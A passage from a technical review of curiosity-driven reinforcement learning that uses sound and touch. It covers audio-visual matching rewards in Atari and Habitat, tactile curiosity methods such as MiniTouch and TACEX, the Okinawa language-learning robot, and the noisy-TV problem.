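This is modest evidence. If two methods were equally good, a method named in advance would win at least 8 of 12 games by luck about one time in five, and at least 9 about one time in fourteen. The choice of games probably helped too. Dean and colleagues left out games with background music, such as Road Runner and Super Mario Bros., where the method should do badly. They also left out games without audio, which was unavoidable, but they counted Pong and Amidar among these, although Gan and colleagues used Amidar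 in their own sound experiments.

Dean and colleagues also checked whether the vision-only agents had lost only because they had no sound. In one test, they joined image and sound features into a single list and had the rival network predict the next list. Its agents did about as well as they had without sound. In the game Gravitar, adding sound to Random Network Distillation didn't improve its results either. They attribute this to differences in scale and in how often the two kinds of features are active, which make it hard to use both in one error. A discriminator outputs only one probability, so it doesn't have to balance an error in pixels against an error in sound.

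The matching agents made progress in Gravitar, one of the games that researchers classify as hard to explore, while the other agents' scores barely improved. Dean and colleagues suspect that the game's pictures alone do not change in very interesting ways, but that its combinations of pictures and sounds do. On the other hard games they tried, no method succeeded in the available training time.

Some of the failures occur because the discriminator learns too quickly, not because of noise. In Qbert, the player's character jumps between cubes, and every jump makes the same sound. The discriminator soon learns that the sight and sound of a jump belong together, so the reward nearly disappears, even though a good score requires many more jumps. Dean and colleagues also found an accurate discriminator and low rewards in Atlantis.

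A curiosity reward can reasonably fade once the agent has learned something, but the matching reward fades too early. The discriminator has learned only that pictures of jumping go with sounds of jumping. It may not have learned which cube a jump leads to, or which jumps are dangerous. A forward model that predicts images would still make errors about these things, so its agent would still have a reason to jump. The matching reward gives the agent no reason to learn regularities that leave the relation between sight and sound unchanged.

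In Space Invaders and Beam Rider, the discriminator had the opposite problem. Sounds that repeat at fixed intervals and match nothing on screen kept it from learning even basic pairs of sights and sounds, and the agents had little incentive to explore further.

Combining the two kinds of curiosity should help if they fail in different places. Dean and colleagues added the prediction error to the matching reward, and agents given both rewards beat agents given only the prediction error in 10 of the 12 games. In Alien, agents given both averaged a final score of 593, compared with 359 for prediction alone and 108 for matching alone. A simple sum may not be the best mixture, and Dean and colleagues suggest switching between the two rewards instead.

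### A sound source in an apartment

The second test took place in Habitat, a simulator in which an agent moves through scans of real homes. Dean and colleagues chose the largest apartment in their collection, with 211 locations and four viewing directions at each. The agent could turn left or right or move forward. It had no destination, and the researchers measured how quickly it visited every location. They ran each method three times, from a different starting point each time.

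The matching agents covered the whole apartment about three times faster than agents rewarded for mispredicting images, but only about as fast as agents with Random Network Distillation, the reward for unfamiliar images. The matching agents spread their visits more evenly, and in the first 2,000 episodes they visited the least-visited locations about eight times as often as agents using the next-best method. One reviewer wondered why even a randomly moving agent reached so much of the apartment. With 211 locations, the apartment may be too small to separate good explorers from mediocre ones.

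Dean and colleagues regarded this as their most promising result, because the simulator computes sight and sound from the same physical surroundings. That seems right for exploration, but the experiment is less useful than the billiard table for the claim about causes, even though it looks more realistic, because nothing the agent did in the apartment made a sound. A source at a fixed location played a fixed clip, and the simulator computed how it would sound from the agent's position. The clip might be loud in one room and faint in another, so it gave the discriminator a rough indication of where the agent was. An unfamiliar pair of image and sound therefore meant an unfamiliar place. This may also explain why Random Network Distillation was about as fast, since an unfamiliar image usually means an unfamiliar place too.

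On the billiard table, by contrast, the robot had to hit something to hear a collision. The agent in the apartment changes what it hears by moving, so it does intervene on its own position, but it could visit all 211 locations without learning anything about how objects behave.

Repeating the experiment today could be difficult. *A conceptual framework for learning to listen by reward* reports that Habitat's audio is available only through an abandoned branch of the software, and that the project's maintainers have archived the component that computes the sound. The paper also describes a common simplification in such work, in which the simulation generates the whole clip anew at each position instead of updating the acoustics continuously as the agent walks.

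### Teaching an arm that mostly hears silence

Xufeng Zhao and three colleagues at the University of Hamburg wanted a sound-based reward for a robot arm. In *Impact Makes a Sound and Sound Makes an Impact*, they argue that shuffling fails on a robot because silence fits almost any picture. If one moment in a hundred contains a noise, about 98 of every 100 shuffled pairs replace silence with silence. Dean and colleagues' weight would cancel these pairs, leaving only about two in a hundred to learn from. If noises came at random, more than a quarter of the 128-step stretches would contain no noise.

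Their Intrinsic Sound Curiosity Module therefore gives up shuffling. A network receives three successive images and outputs the probability $p$ that there is a sound at that moment. A threshold then separates real sounds from background noise, with $y = 1$ for a sound and $y = 0$ for silence. The loss is

$$L^{\text{sound}}_t = -100\, y_t \ln p_t - (1 - y_t) \ln(1 - p_t).$$

Without the factor of 100, the network could output almost zero for every image and nearly always be right. The factor makes this strategy expensive. A network that couldn't tell the images apart would now do best with

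$$p = \frac{100 \times 0.01}{100 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx 0.50,$$

instead of 0.01. From there it can reduce its loss in both directions, by finding visual signs of contact and visual signs of its absence.

The loss also determines the reward, through $r^{\text{sound}}_t = \ln(L^{\text{sound}}_t + 1)$. When the network outputs 0.50, a knock produces a loss of about 69 and a reward of 4.25, while silence gives a reward of 0.53. If the network then learns to recognise contact and outputs 0.9 whenever the gripper hits a cube, the knock is no longer very surprising by the standard of the earlier methods, but its reward is still 2.45. The reward falls to 0.1 only when the network outputs 0.999. The factor of 100 helps the network learn, but it also keeps the reward for noise high long after the network has learned to predict it. In practice, this brings the reward close to a simple bonus for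 making noise.

To give the arm some guidance before the first knock, Zhao and colleagues combine this reward with that of the vision-only Intrinsic Curiosity Module:

$$r_t = 0.8\, r^{\text{sound}}_t + 0.2\, r^{\text{vision}}_t .$$

The sound network also helps train the image encoder, but there the weights are reversed, with 0.2 for sound and 0.8 for vision.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm, with a camera and a microphone above the table. The cubes on the table differed in properties such as material, mass and bounciness. The arm first explored for 200,000 steps without a task. The researchers then froze the encoder, switched off the sound, and gave the arm 30,000 steps to learn to push one or more cubes out of a red circle. The arm earned one point for success and lost a fiftieth of a point for each step, and an attempt ended after 50 steps. The researchers averaged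 the results over four runs.

Arms that had played freely learned the task much faster than an arm that started from scratch, and arms that had played with sound did better than those that had used vision alone. Zhao and colleagues plot these gains as learning curves but give no figures for their size. This test still reveals more than counting collisions does, because the arms could not hear during it, so any benefit of sound had to come from something the encoder or the policy had retained.

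The faster learning might have come from a simple habit, however, because an arm that has learned to hit cubes is already good at pushing them out of a circle. During free play, the arms with sound completed the task by accident more often than the others, although they received no points for it. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing arms that kept the encoder from free play but started with a new policy. The encoder trained with sound again led to faster learning. Arms that also kept their old policy did better still, whether or not they had trained with sound.

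The encoder result is the more interesting of the two, because a policy with no previously learned behavior had to learn from what the encoder provided. Predicting sounds may have taught the encoder which visual details matter for contact. But the arms with sound also touched the cubes more often, so their encoder trained on images with more moving cubes, and this alone could have improved it. Training a vision-only encoder on the recordings of an arm that had explored with sound could separate the two explanations.

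### Tapping real objects

Free play of 200,000 steps is practical only in simulation. CAVER, a robot that taps household objects (Macesanu et al., 2025), takes about 53 seconds per recorded tap, including failed attempts and replanning. At that rate, 200,000 taps would take four months.

The robot's memory of sounds and appearances needs no training phase, so the robot can use each tap for its next prediction. It can also use the memory in reverse, looking up the recording most similar to a given sound to see what kind of surface produced that recording.

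Here too, the robot learns which sights and sounds belong together, but nobody has to shuffle them. The robot chooses each tap in advance by how unfamiliar the point looks, so it doesn't compute a reward afterwards.

Macesanu and colleagues tested CAVER in kitchen, garage and playroom settings, each with five arrangements of objects on a table. Some objects returned in later arrangements. One competing strategy chose points at random from everything in view. Another went through the objects in turn and tapped a random point on each. CAVER also takes the objects in turn, so the second comparison isolates the effect of choosing points by appearance.

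The researchers compared the robot's predictions with separate test recordings of every part of every object. They measured the difference in timbre, the quality that distinguishes two sounds of equal pitch and loudness. CAVER's lead was clearest in the later arrangements, where the other two strategies wasted taps on objects that had already appeared. This supports using visual unfamiliarity on a real robot. But neither of the other strategies was a curiosity method, so the experiment doesn't show whether prediction error or ensemble disagreement would have chosen better taps.

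The highest figure, up to 87%, came from a test in which a classifier used the robot's recordings to assign points to one of six materials (ceramic, glass, metal, plastic, rubber or wood). Guessing would give about 17%. Sight and sound together beat either sense alone in all three settings, and sound alone beat sight alone where many objects were of the same type. All the classifiers learned from recordings that CAVER had collected, taken in random order, so the test shows that adding sound helps but doesn't show whether CAVER's way of choosing taps does.

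For the melodies, the robot first explored an instrument by tapping it, then tried to find the source of each note a person played. It chose the correct xylophone key 64% of the time and the correct drum hit 68% of the time, or 66% overall.

The test of action recognition covered only one action, in which a person picked up an object and set it down on a plate. The robot knew the plate and had to identify the object from the sound. It had earlier tapped the objects and the plate separately, so it added each object's predicted sound to the plate's and looked for the combination that best matched what it heard. People's average of 27% suggests that the task was hard. The robot's 42% shows that it could use its recordings to interpret a collision it had not heard before. However, the robot did not discover the rule that two objects in contact sound like the sum of their separate sounds, because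 the researchers supplied it.

Judging by appearance also caused problems in the tests, which included two white mugs, one plastic and one ceramic. The robot struggled to predict their sounds. A discriminator like Dean and colleagues' could accept both sounds as suitable for a white mug, but it couldn't identify which mug would make which sound. Macesanu and colleagues write that a definitive solution would require the robot to recognise individual objects. Until then, it can tap a mug again during a task to find out which one it has.

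For now, the robot also needs a correct list of the objects in the scene. It cannot yet handle continuous sounds, such as dragging, or filter out background noise.

Other current work on robots and sound often starts from human demonstrations instead of curiosity. *Listen Before Act* (2026) presents ListenVLA, a policy for robot arms that takes images, instructions and sound as input. Its training includes pairs of demonstrations that look alike but differ in their sounds and in what happens next, so the policy has to learn how sound should change its actions. The researchers then replace the sound while keeping the images, the instruction, the robot's position and the random noise in its action generator the same. If the action changes, the new sound must have caused the change. This intervention on the policy's input tests whether the robot uses sound to choose its actions, but not whether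 it has learned what made the sound.

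## How does touch direct an agent's curiosity towards objects?

A force sensor in a gripper registers almost nothing until the gripper presses against something, so surprises in touch come almost entirely from contact. That makes touch an attractive basis for a curiosity reward. A microphone, by contrast, picks up background music as readily as the knock of the gripper on a box. With either sense, the arm gets almost no guidance before its first contact.

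Robots can also be penalised for contact. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted robots to handle fragile things gently, so they subtracted a penalty for excessive impact force from the task reward. With the penalty alone, the policies got stuck avoiding all contact. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one clumsy contact in a thousand completes the task, which earns 1 point, and the average contact loses 0.01 points for its impact. A contact then earns $0.001 - 0.01 = -0.009$ points on average, while avoiding everything earns 0, so training pushes the arm away from objects before it becomes skilful. A bonus of 0.02 for each surprising contact would raise the average to $+0.011$, and the arm would keep practising. Huang and colleagues did find that a reward based on surprise stopped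 the policies from avoiding contact.

### Predicting force from a picture

In *Haptics-based Curiosity for Sparse-reward Tasks*, Rajeswar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) got the arm to explore mainly by rewarding it for surprise about touch. The figures below come from an earlier version, posted in 2021 under the name Touch-based Curiosity.

The method uses cross-modal prediction, in which a network predicts the force on the gripper from the camera image. The arm's reward is the difference between the predicted and measured forces. If the gripper hovers beside the box, both forces are zero and the arm gets no reward. When the gripper first hits the box, the network still predicts almost no force, so the reward is large. Once the network has learned what force to expect when the image shows the gripper against a red surface, ordinary bumps earn less. Touching an unexpectedly heavy or stiff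 object would then earn the arm more than bumping the box again.

This reward alone left the arm inactive, because the reward can stay high while the arm holds still. A picture shows that the gripper is touching the box but hardly shows how hard it is pressing. Suppose the arm presses with 2 newtons half the time and 8 newtons the other half, and the two pictures look the same. The network's best prediction is 5, which is wrong by 3 every time. With a squared error, the arm receives a reward of 9 at every step while it leans on the box, without having to move the box.

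Rajeswar and colleagues therefore mixed in the error of a visual forward model $f$, which predicts image features. Written with squared distances and up to an overall scale, the reward is

$$r_t = \big\|\, h(v_t) - \tau_t \,\big\|^2 + \lambda\, \big\|\, f(\phi(v_t), a_t) - \phi(v_{t+1}) \,\big\|^2 ,$$

where $v_t$ is the camera image, $\tau_t$ is the force on the gripper, $h$ is the network that predicts force, and $\lambda$ sets how much the visual error counts relative to the touch error. A box that nobody moves is easy to predict visually, so leaning on it earns nothing from the second term. A box that slides, turns or tips over does earn something. Here is how the choice of $\lambda$ could tip the balance in the example, with invented errors for the sliding box:

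| Behaviour | Touch error | Visual error | Reward with $\lambda = 0$ | Reward with $\lambda = 1$ | Reward with $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning on the box | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Pushing it across the table | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

Raising $\lambda$ shifts the reward from favouring steady contact to favouring moving the object. If $\lambda$ is too high, the touch term hardly matters and the reward becomes vision-only curiosity, directed mainly at the arm's own movements. The right value depends on the scales of the two errors, so researchers have to find it by trial.

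The two reward terms also concern different kinds of knowledge. The network that predicts force from an image learns which sights go with which forces. Only the visual forward model receives the action as input, so only its term involves predicting what a movement will do.

### Pushing, opening and lifting in MiniTouch

To test the method, Rajeswar and colleagues built MiniTouch, a benchmark in which a simulated Franka arm performs tasks that need contact, such as pushing an object, opening a door and picking an object up. Their tests also included 200 object shapes that had not appeared in training.

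In these experiments, an arm first explored without a task. It then learned a task with a sparse reward, which it received only when it succeeded. The researchers reused the recordings from the first phase by marking each step with the reward it would have earned in the task. If the arm had happened to pull the door open while exploring, it could now learn from that success.

The table compares success rates after one million steps with those of the vision-only Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). Each rate is averaged over five runs from different random starting points.

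| Task | Touch-based Curiosity | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 0.733 | 0.597 |
| Opening a door | 0.983 | 0.114 |
| Picking up | 0.891 | 0.780 |

Touch curiosity had its largest lead on the door task, where the arm opened the door almost every time, compared with about one time in nine with ICM. A closed door may suit touch unusually well. When the gripper first tugs at a handle, the force jumps while the picture barely changes, so a reward based on images does little to encourage more tugging. A loose object moves as soon as the arm hits it, so the picture changes too, which may explain why the lead is only 11 to 14 percentage points on the other two tasks. With five runs per method, leads of that size are encouraging but could shrink with more runs.

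The mixed reward already contains a visual forward error much like ICM's, so the comparison comes fairly close to measuring what touch adds. However, the arm's policy also received the touch readings as an input, so the reward can account for all of the improvement in MiniTouch only if the ICM-trained arm received them too.

The researchers also tested whether it mattered to predict one sense from another, by comparing their method with a version that predicted touch from touch. The cross-modal version did better and needed fewer steps. A likely reason is that past force is a poor guide to first contact. While the gripper moves through the air, every recent reading is zero, whether the box is one centimetre ahead or a metre away. A network without a camera can't distinguish these cases, so its prediction error is about as large on the thousandth bump against the same box as on the tenth,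 and the reward does little to push the arm towards anything else. A network with a camera can learn to predict the bump. The reward for it then fades, and to get more, the arm has to find a contact whose force the network can't yet predict from the image.

### Splitting the uncertainty by sense

Prediction error can stay high even for a contact the arm has practised for hours, such as leaning on the box. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) instead reward ensemble disagreement, the spread among several models' predictions. After enough practice, all the models would predict 5 newtons for the leaning arm, so leaning would earn no reward.

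Iten and colleagues designed their method, TACEX, to address another problem with using disagreement alone. An arm can move through empty air in countless ways, and each new way changes the camera image. Models that have not been trained on a particular fast, jerky swing will disagree about the next image. More data would remove this disagreement, but a robot that collects it spends most of its training far from any object.

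TACEX therefore computes the disagreement separately for each sense and gives each part its own weight:

$$r_t = \sum_m \omega_m\, u_m(x_t, a_t).$$

Here $u_m$ is the models' disagreement about what sense $m$ will register next, and $\omega_m$ is its weight in the sum. The sum covers vision, touch, and a set of internal features that the system learns. Setting every weight to 1 gives an unweighted sum.

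The arm, the box and the block show what the weights can do. Suppose the arm can choose between a fast swing in the air and a gentle nudge against the blue block, and the models disagree by the following invented amounts:

| Movement | Disagreement about the picture | Disagreement about touch | Unweighted sum | Touch only | Touch counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast swing in the air | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
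| Nudge against the block | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

With the unweighted sum, the robot prefers the swing because its uncertainty about the picture outweighs its uncertainty about touch. With touch only, it prefers the nudge. Giving touch four times the weight also makes it prefer the nudge, while keeping some interest in how things look. Equal weights don't always make the robot prefer the swing. The result depends on the scales of the two disagreements, which depend on how the sensors and networks represent their signals.

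TACEX also uses a richer touch signal than MiniTouch. The robot's simulated gripper produces a force map, which records how hard an object presses against each part of a fingertip and how hard it drags sideways. If the box starts to rotate between the fingers, one edge presses harder while the other presses less, so the total force might hardly change. The map would show this rotation, which a sensor that reports only the total could miss. The models therefore have more to predict after the gripper has closed on something, and their predictions can differ in more ways.

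Iten and colleagues point out that earlier touch rewards lacked some or all of this. One design rewarded the size of the force, so an arm could keep earning the same reward by squeezing the same box forever. Huang and colleagues' design based curiosity on a single number, the force of the impact. Rajeswar and colleagues used the total force and twist on the gripper.

### Grasping without being asked to

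In their first experiments, Iten and colleagues gave the robot only the curiosity reward, with no task reward or human demonstrations. The robot still learned to grasp and handle an object. An untrained policy almost never completes a grasp by chance, but the robot receives a touch reward for each step towards one. Brushing against the object produces a new pattern on the fingertips, closing the fingers produces others, and lifting adds the object's weight and the chance that it slips.

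The researchers measured the fraction of steps the robot spent grasping. This is a stricter measure than Gan and colleagues' count of collisions on the billiard table, since a robot can collide with things without any skill. But neither one measures how well the models predicted the results.

Iten and colleagues also tested whether the experience was useful afterwards. They used the recordings from free exploration to train a policy to pick up an object and place it at a target. The training was offline, meaning that the algorithm learned from stored experience and the robot got no further practice. It worked, so the recordings must have contained enough successful and unsuccessful handling to learn from. If the robot had spent its time swinging through the air, the recordings would not have shown how an object behaves between two fingers.

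Only the robot's recordings carry over to this test, so it can't succeed through a habit of hitting things, as the arms could when Zhao and colleagues let them keep their old policy. But the test doesn't evaluate the models that produced the curiosity reward. A robot could collect excellent data with models that predict rather badly, provided they disagree about the situations worth recording.

In a separate set of experiments, TACEX steered a policy pretrained on demonstrations. Supplying touch as an input helped, but the robot did best when the reward also counted disagreement about touch.

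### Four objects, and a favourite

With one object on the table, a robot that seeks contact can only touch that object or the table. Iten and colleagues then put out four objects and measured how the robot divided its grasps among them. They used an effective number of objects, $2^H$, where

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and $p_i$ is the share of grasps that went to object $i$. A robot that grasps only one object scores 1. One that divides its grasps equally between two scores 2, and one that treats all four alike scores 4.

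Over five runs, robots with curiosity about touch alone scored about 1 on average, compared with about 2 when the reward also included disagreement about vision.

A curious robot can settle on a single object, even though its models disagree less as they learn how that object feels, which should make the other three objects more attractive. To reach another object, the robot has to cross empty air, where all the models correctly predict that the fingertips will feel nothing, so the reward is zero until the new contact happens. Turning the object already in the gripper, squeezing it at an edge or letting it slip gives some reward immediately. A robot whose learning algorithm discounts later rewards can therefore easily stay with the object it is holding.

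The visual part of the reward can draw the robot from one object to another. The models may disagree about how an unfamiliar object will look when the arm approaches it, blocks part of it from view or knocks it aside, and the robot receives some of the reward for this disagreement before contact. But if the visual part is weighted too heavily, the robot makes pointless swings. Iten and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between focused contact and variety. Their experiments used weights that people had fixed in advance, and they suggest letting the robot adjust them as it learns.

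An effective number of 2 could mean that the robot handled two objects equally and ignored the other two. It could also mean that the robot made 80% of its grasps on one object and divided the rest evenly among the other three, since $H$ is then about 1.04 and $2^H$ is again about 2. The robot would know two objects well and the others not at all in the first case, but only one well and the rest slightly in the second. Either way, even with vision added, the robot was still far from handling all four objects equally.

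The objects a robot chooses to touch limit what it can learn about causes. A robot that only grasps one box can learn in detail how that box responds to being squeezed, lifted and dropped, but without a second object to compare, it cannot learn whether a different weight, material or shape would change the response.

### A robot that takes orders

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), split curiosity by sense for a different purpose. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, they asked how a learner can learn to understand many sentences after practising only a few. *Science Advances* published the study in July 2026.

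The simulated robot looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels and an arm that swings sideways and up and down. Its camera records colour and distance at only 16 by 16 pixels. Sixteen touch sensors on the body, arm and hand each report what fraction of the last step they spent in contact with an object, but not how hard the contact was. The robot also senses the angles and speeds of its arm joints.

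In every episode, a command voice gives an order such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible orders. Two objects stand at random positions, the one named in the order and another chosen at random. The robot has 30 steps to carry out the order and earns a task reward if it does. It trained on 60 of the 180 orders, and the researchers tested it on the other 120, which required it to combine familiar words in new ways.

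A second voice, called the feedback voice, speaks whenever the robot achieves any possible goal. If the robot is told to watch the red pillar but pushes the green cone forward instead, the voice says that it has pushed the green cone forward. The robot earns no task reward for this, but it can learn what those words mean.

The robot's curiosity reward measures how much an observation changes the model's beliefs. Before each observation, the model has a probability distribution over some hidden variables that summarise the situation, called the prior. After the observation it has an updated one, the posterior. There are separate hidden variables for each sense. The reward is the weighted sum of the distances between the two:

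$$r^{\text{curiosity}}_t = \sum_i \eta_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, q(z_{t,i}) \,\|\, p(z_{t,i}) \,\big].$$

In this formula, $p$ is the prior and $q$ the posterior for sense $i$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1, it equals half the squared distance between their centres. Suppose the arm swings at an object and a touch sensor detects a contact that the model did not predict. If the centre moves from 0 in the prior to 2 in the posterior, the divergence is $2^2/2 = 2$. A contact that the model had roughly predicted might move the centre by only 0.2, giving a divergence of 0.02.

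As in the basic recipe for curiosity, the forward model learns to reduce the same quantity that the policy learns to increase. The reward weights were 1 for touch, 1 for body position, 0.3 for the feedback voice and 0.03 for vision. A shift of 2 in a belief about touch would therefore earn a reward of 2, while the same shift in a belief about vision would earn 0.06, so a visual belief has to change much more to earn as much as a touch.

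### What curiosity changed in Okinawa

Tinker and colleagues compared three groups of ten robots. The first had no curiosity reward, the second had one for vision, touch and body position, and the third had one for these and the feedback voice. All three groups earned the task reward, whereas the play in TACEX was reward-free.

After 60,000 episodes, the robots with every kind of curiosity carried out 85.1% of the orders they had not trained on, compared with 41% for the robots without curiosity. The more senses the curiosity reward covered, the better the robots did. The gain was largest for difficult actions such as pushing, according to OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026). To push an object, the robot has to find the right one, drive up to it and then move it in the right direction. Practice at touching things presumably helps more with pushing than with watching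 a pillar from a distance.

Curiosity made the robots learn faster, but robots trained without it for twice as long still reached 80.8% success. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity isn't strictly necessary for this kind of generalisation. It wasn't sufficient either. When they cut the vocabulary to four verbs, four colours and three shapes, success on untrained orders ended at only 29%, because the robot met too few combinations to work out what each word contributed.

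OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes a phase resembling play halfway through the curious robots' training. The robots repeatedly did things unrelated to the command they were given, such as knocking objects over, which no task required. This behaviour would be expected from the reward, since a falling pillar changes beliefs about touch, vision and body position at once. Jun Tani, the study's senior author, cautions that the robots "are not thinking like children".

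It is unclear how much of the gain came from touch, because the researchers switched on curiosity about touch, vision and body position together, and no group was curious about touch alone. Touch had a high weight, but its contribution to the total reward also depends on how often the robot's beliefs about touch change. If they rarely change, a weight of 1 may contribute less than a weight of 0.03 on a picture that changes at every step.

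The feedback voice also makes it harder to tell what the bodily senses contribute. It speaks only when the robot achieves a goal the researchers defined, so a robot that is curious about the voice has a reason to achieve goals it hasn't achieved before. Like the coin's jingle in an Atari game, the voice marks which of the many things a robot can do to a pillar count as achievements. The group without curiosity about the voice therefore provides better evidence of the bodily senses' contribution, and it did worse than the group with that curiosity.

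In another test of what the robots' model had learned, the researchers let a robot observe its surroundings for one step, then fed it its own predictions in place of real observations. The fully trained robot still managed to follow an order to touch the top of a yellow pillar, and its predicted images mostly matched what it would have seen. Halfway through training, the same robot had wandered off and predicted an object that didn't exist. So the fully trained model could predict the results of a series of movements well enough to act on them. But the test used only one order and wasn't a systematic comparison, and both versions of the robot were curious, so it provides little evidence about whether curiosity made the model more accurate.

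### From simulated to real fingertips

The MiniTouch, TACEX and Okinawa results all come from simulation, where touch is cleaner than on a real robot. An idle simulated sensor reads exactly zero, every contact follows the same equations, and nothing wears out. A real fingertip gives slightly different readings for the same press, and its calibration drifts over weeks. Iten and colleagues chose force maps partly because earlier work had transferred them between simulated and real sensors, but they haven't tested whether TACEX can distinguish this noise and drift from something worth learning about an object. Their gripper had two parallel fingers, and their tasks included no soft or fragile objects. A reward for uncertain contacts also doesn't limit how hard the robot presses.

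Curiosity about touch has worked on real hardware on a smaller scale. In *Learning tactile skills through curious exploration*, Pape, Oddo, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2012) fitted a robot finger with an array of tiny touch sensors and let it learn, without a teacher, how to move to explore by touch. But the finger didn't have to find an object across a table, lift it or keep it from slipping.

For a whole arm, resetting the objects may be a bigger obstacle than the number of training steps. At ten steps per second, the million steps of one MiniTouch run would take about 28 hours. The Okinawa robot trained for 60,000 episodes, each starting with two objects in new positions. If a person or a second machine needed ten seconds to place them, this alone would take about a week of nonstop work for one robot, and the experiment compared three groups of ten.

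## When does the reward send the agent to the wrong things?

A prediction can fail because the agent has something left to learn, but also because the outcome is random or the agent's model lacks the information it needs. An agent rewarded for every failure can spend its training on events that teach it nothing about objects. Some of the events it mispredicts are also dangerous.

### What an error consists of

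Suppose a sensor reading $X$ varies at random around its average $\mu$, and the forward model predicts the number $f$. Write the error $f - X$ as $(f-\mu) + (\mu - X)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-X)^2\big] = (f-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X).$$

Training can remove the first term, the model's own error, but not the variance. For the arm that leaned on the box, the reward of 9 at every step was entirely variance.

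Rewards based on probabilities split in the same way. If the outcomes have true probabilities $p$ and the network gives them probabilities $\hat p$, the expected log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \hat p(X)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p) + H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

The divergence measures how wrong the network's probabilities are, and the entropy $H(p)$ measures how random the outcome is. For the button that plays one of three sounds at random, a network that starts with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.61, and practice can remove only 0.51 of it. The remaining 1.10, which is $\ln 3$, is the entropy of the button, so the agent continues to receive that much reward per press, on average, however long it practises.

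This adds up to a large sum over a whole training run. In the earlier example of a shooting game, four explosions in a row earned 4.29 in total, and by then the reward had nearly faded. Four presses of the button earn about 4.39, and so do the next four. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing forever is worth $1.10/(1-0.99) = 110$. Something new in the room will draw the agent away only if its expected return is higher than that.

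Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partly hidden scene can have the same effect as a truly random outcome. What counts as noise therefore depends on the model and its inputs as well as on the world.

### The noisy television

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television and never leaves it. Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their games, so they created a simulated television to test for it. Their agent started in a simulated nine-room maze, in the room farthest from a goal worth one point. Agents trained on the goal reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

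The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with random features and with features from inverse dynamics, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. These agents also had the goal reward as a reason to leave the screen, which an agent with curiosity alone would have lacked.

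Inverse-dynamics features are meant to leave out things like leaves in a breeze, and they can also leave out a television that flickers by itself. They fail when the agent holds the remote control. The features must then show whether the channel has changed, because that reveals which action the agent took. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this dependence on the agent's own action as the method's known weak point. The weakness is a problem for robots because most of the noise a robot arm encounters, such as the rattle of a loose lid, comes from its own movements.

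Removing the forward model doesn't solve the problem either. Random Network Distillation rewards unfamiliar images, and static on a screen never repeats. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) warns that if the noise is diffuse enough, an agent may never learn the function it is supposed to imitate, and so may still get stuck watching the noise.

### Does matching avoid the random button?

Dean and colleagues offered the random button as a case that matching handles better than prediction. The earlier calculation for an ideal discriminator, which ignored the weights on shuffled pairs, extends to any amount of pressing. If the agent spends a share $q$ of a stretch of experience at the button, and nothing else makes these sounds, each sound is $q$ times as common overall as it is at the button. The reward per press is then

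$$r = \ln(1+q).$$

| Share of time at the button | Reward per press for matching | Reward per press for prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.10 |

The formula no longer depends on the number of sounds. A button with one fixed sound would give the same reward as a button with three random ones, so the matching reward does ignore randomness in this case. However, the reward rises rather than fades the more often the agent presses, and the same is true of any place with its own sounds. These results come from a calculation that assumes a perfect discriminator, and nobody seems to have tested the method on an actual random button.

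Dean and colleagues did run a different noise test, in which they added random numbers from a bell curve to the image and sound features in three Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, where matching had done better, Space Invaders, where prediction had done better, and Asterix, where both had done well. The prediction agents' scores fell markedly in Asterix and Space Invaders, while the matching agents' scores stayed about the same. The test was harder for the matching agents, because the noise affected both of their senses but only one of the prediction agents'.

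The result shows that matching can find a pattern despite noise. It doesn't show that matching stops the agent from seeking out noise, because the noise was equally strong everywhere and raised the prediction error by a similar amount whatever the agent did. In another check, the games repeated the agent's last action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, but this randomness wasn't tied to a particular place either.

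### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's remedy of 1991 was to reward improvement in the model instead of its error. *Curiosity-Critic* derives a version of this that needs no comparison of old and new models. Suppose that at every step the agent earns the drop in its model's error on everything it has experienced so far. Take a single push against the box, with an error of 6 when the agent first makes it. Later training lowers the error to 4, then 3, and finally 1. The drops are 2, 1 and 2, and they add up to 5, which is the first error minus the last. Without discounting, the agent might as well receive the whole sum at the time of the push:

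$$r_t = e(x_t, a_t \mid \theta_t) - e(x_t, a_t \mid \theta_\infty).$$

Here $e$ is the prediction error, $\theta_t$ is the model at the time of the push, and $\theta_\infty$ is the model at the end of training. For a random outcome, the final error is noise that training cannot remove, so the difference shrinks to zero on average.

Nobody knows the final error in advance. Setting it to zero gives the plain error reward. Using the error just after one training step gives a simple form of Schmidhuber's progress reward. *Curiosity-Critic* instead trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the final error. Judging how hard an outcome is to predict is easier than predicting the outcome, so the critic can be useful long before the model is.

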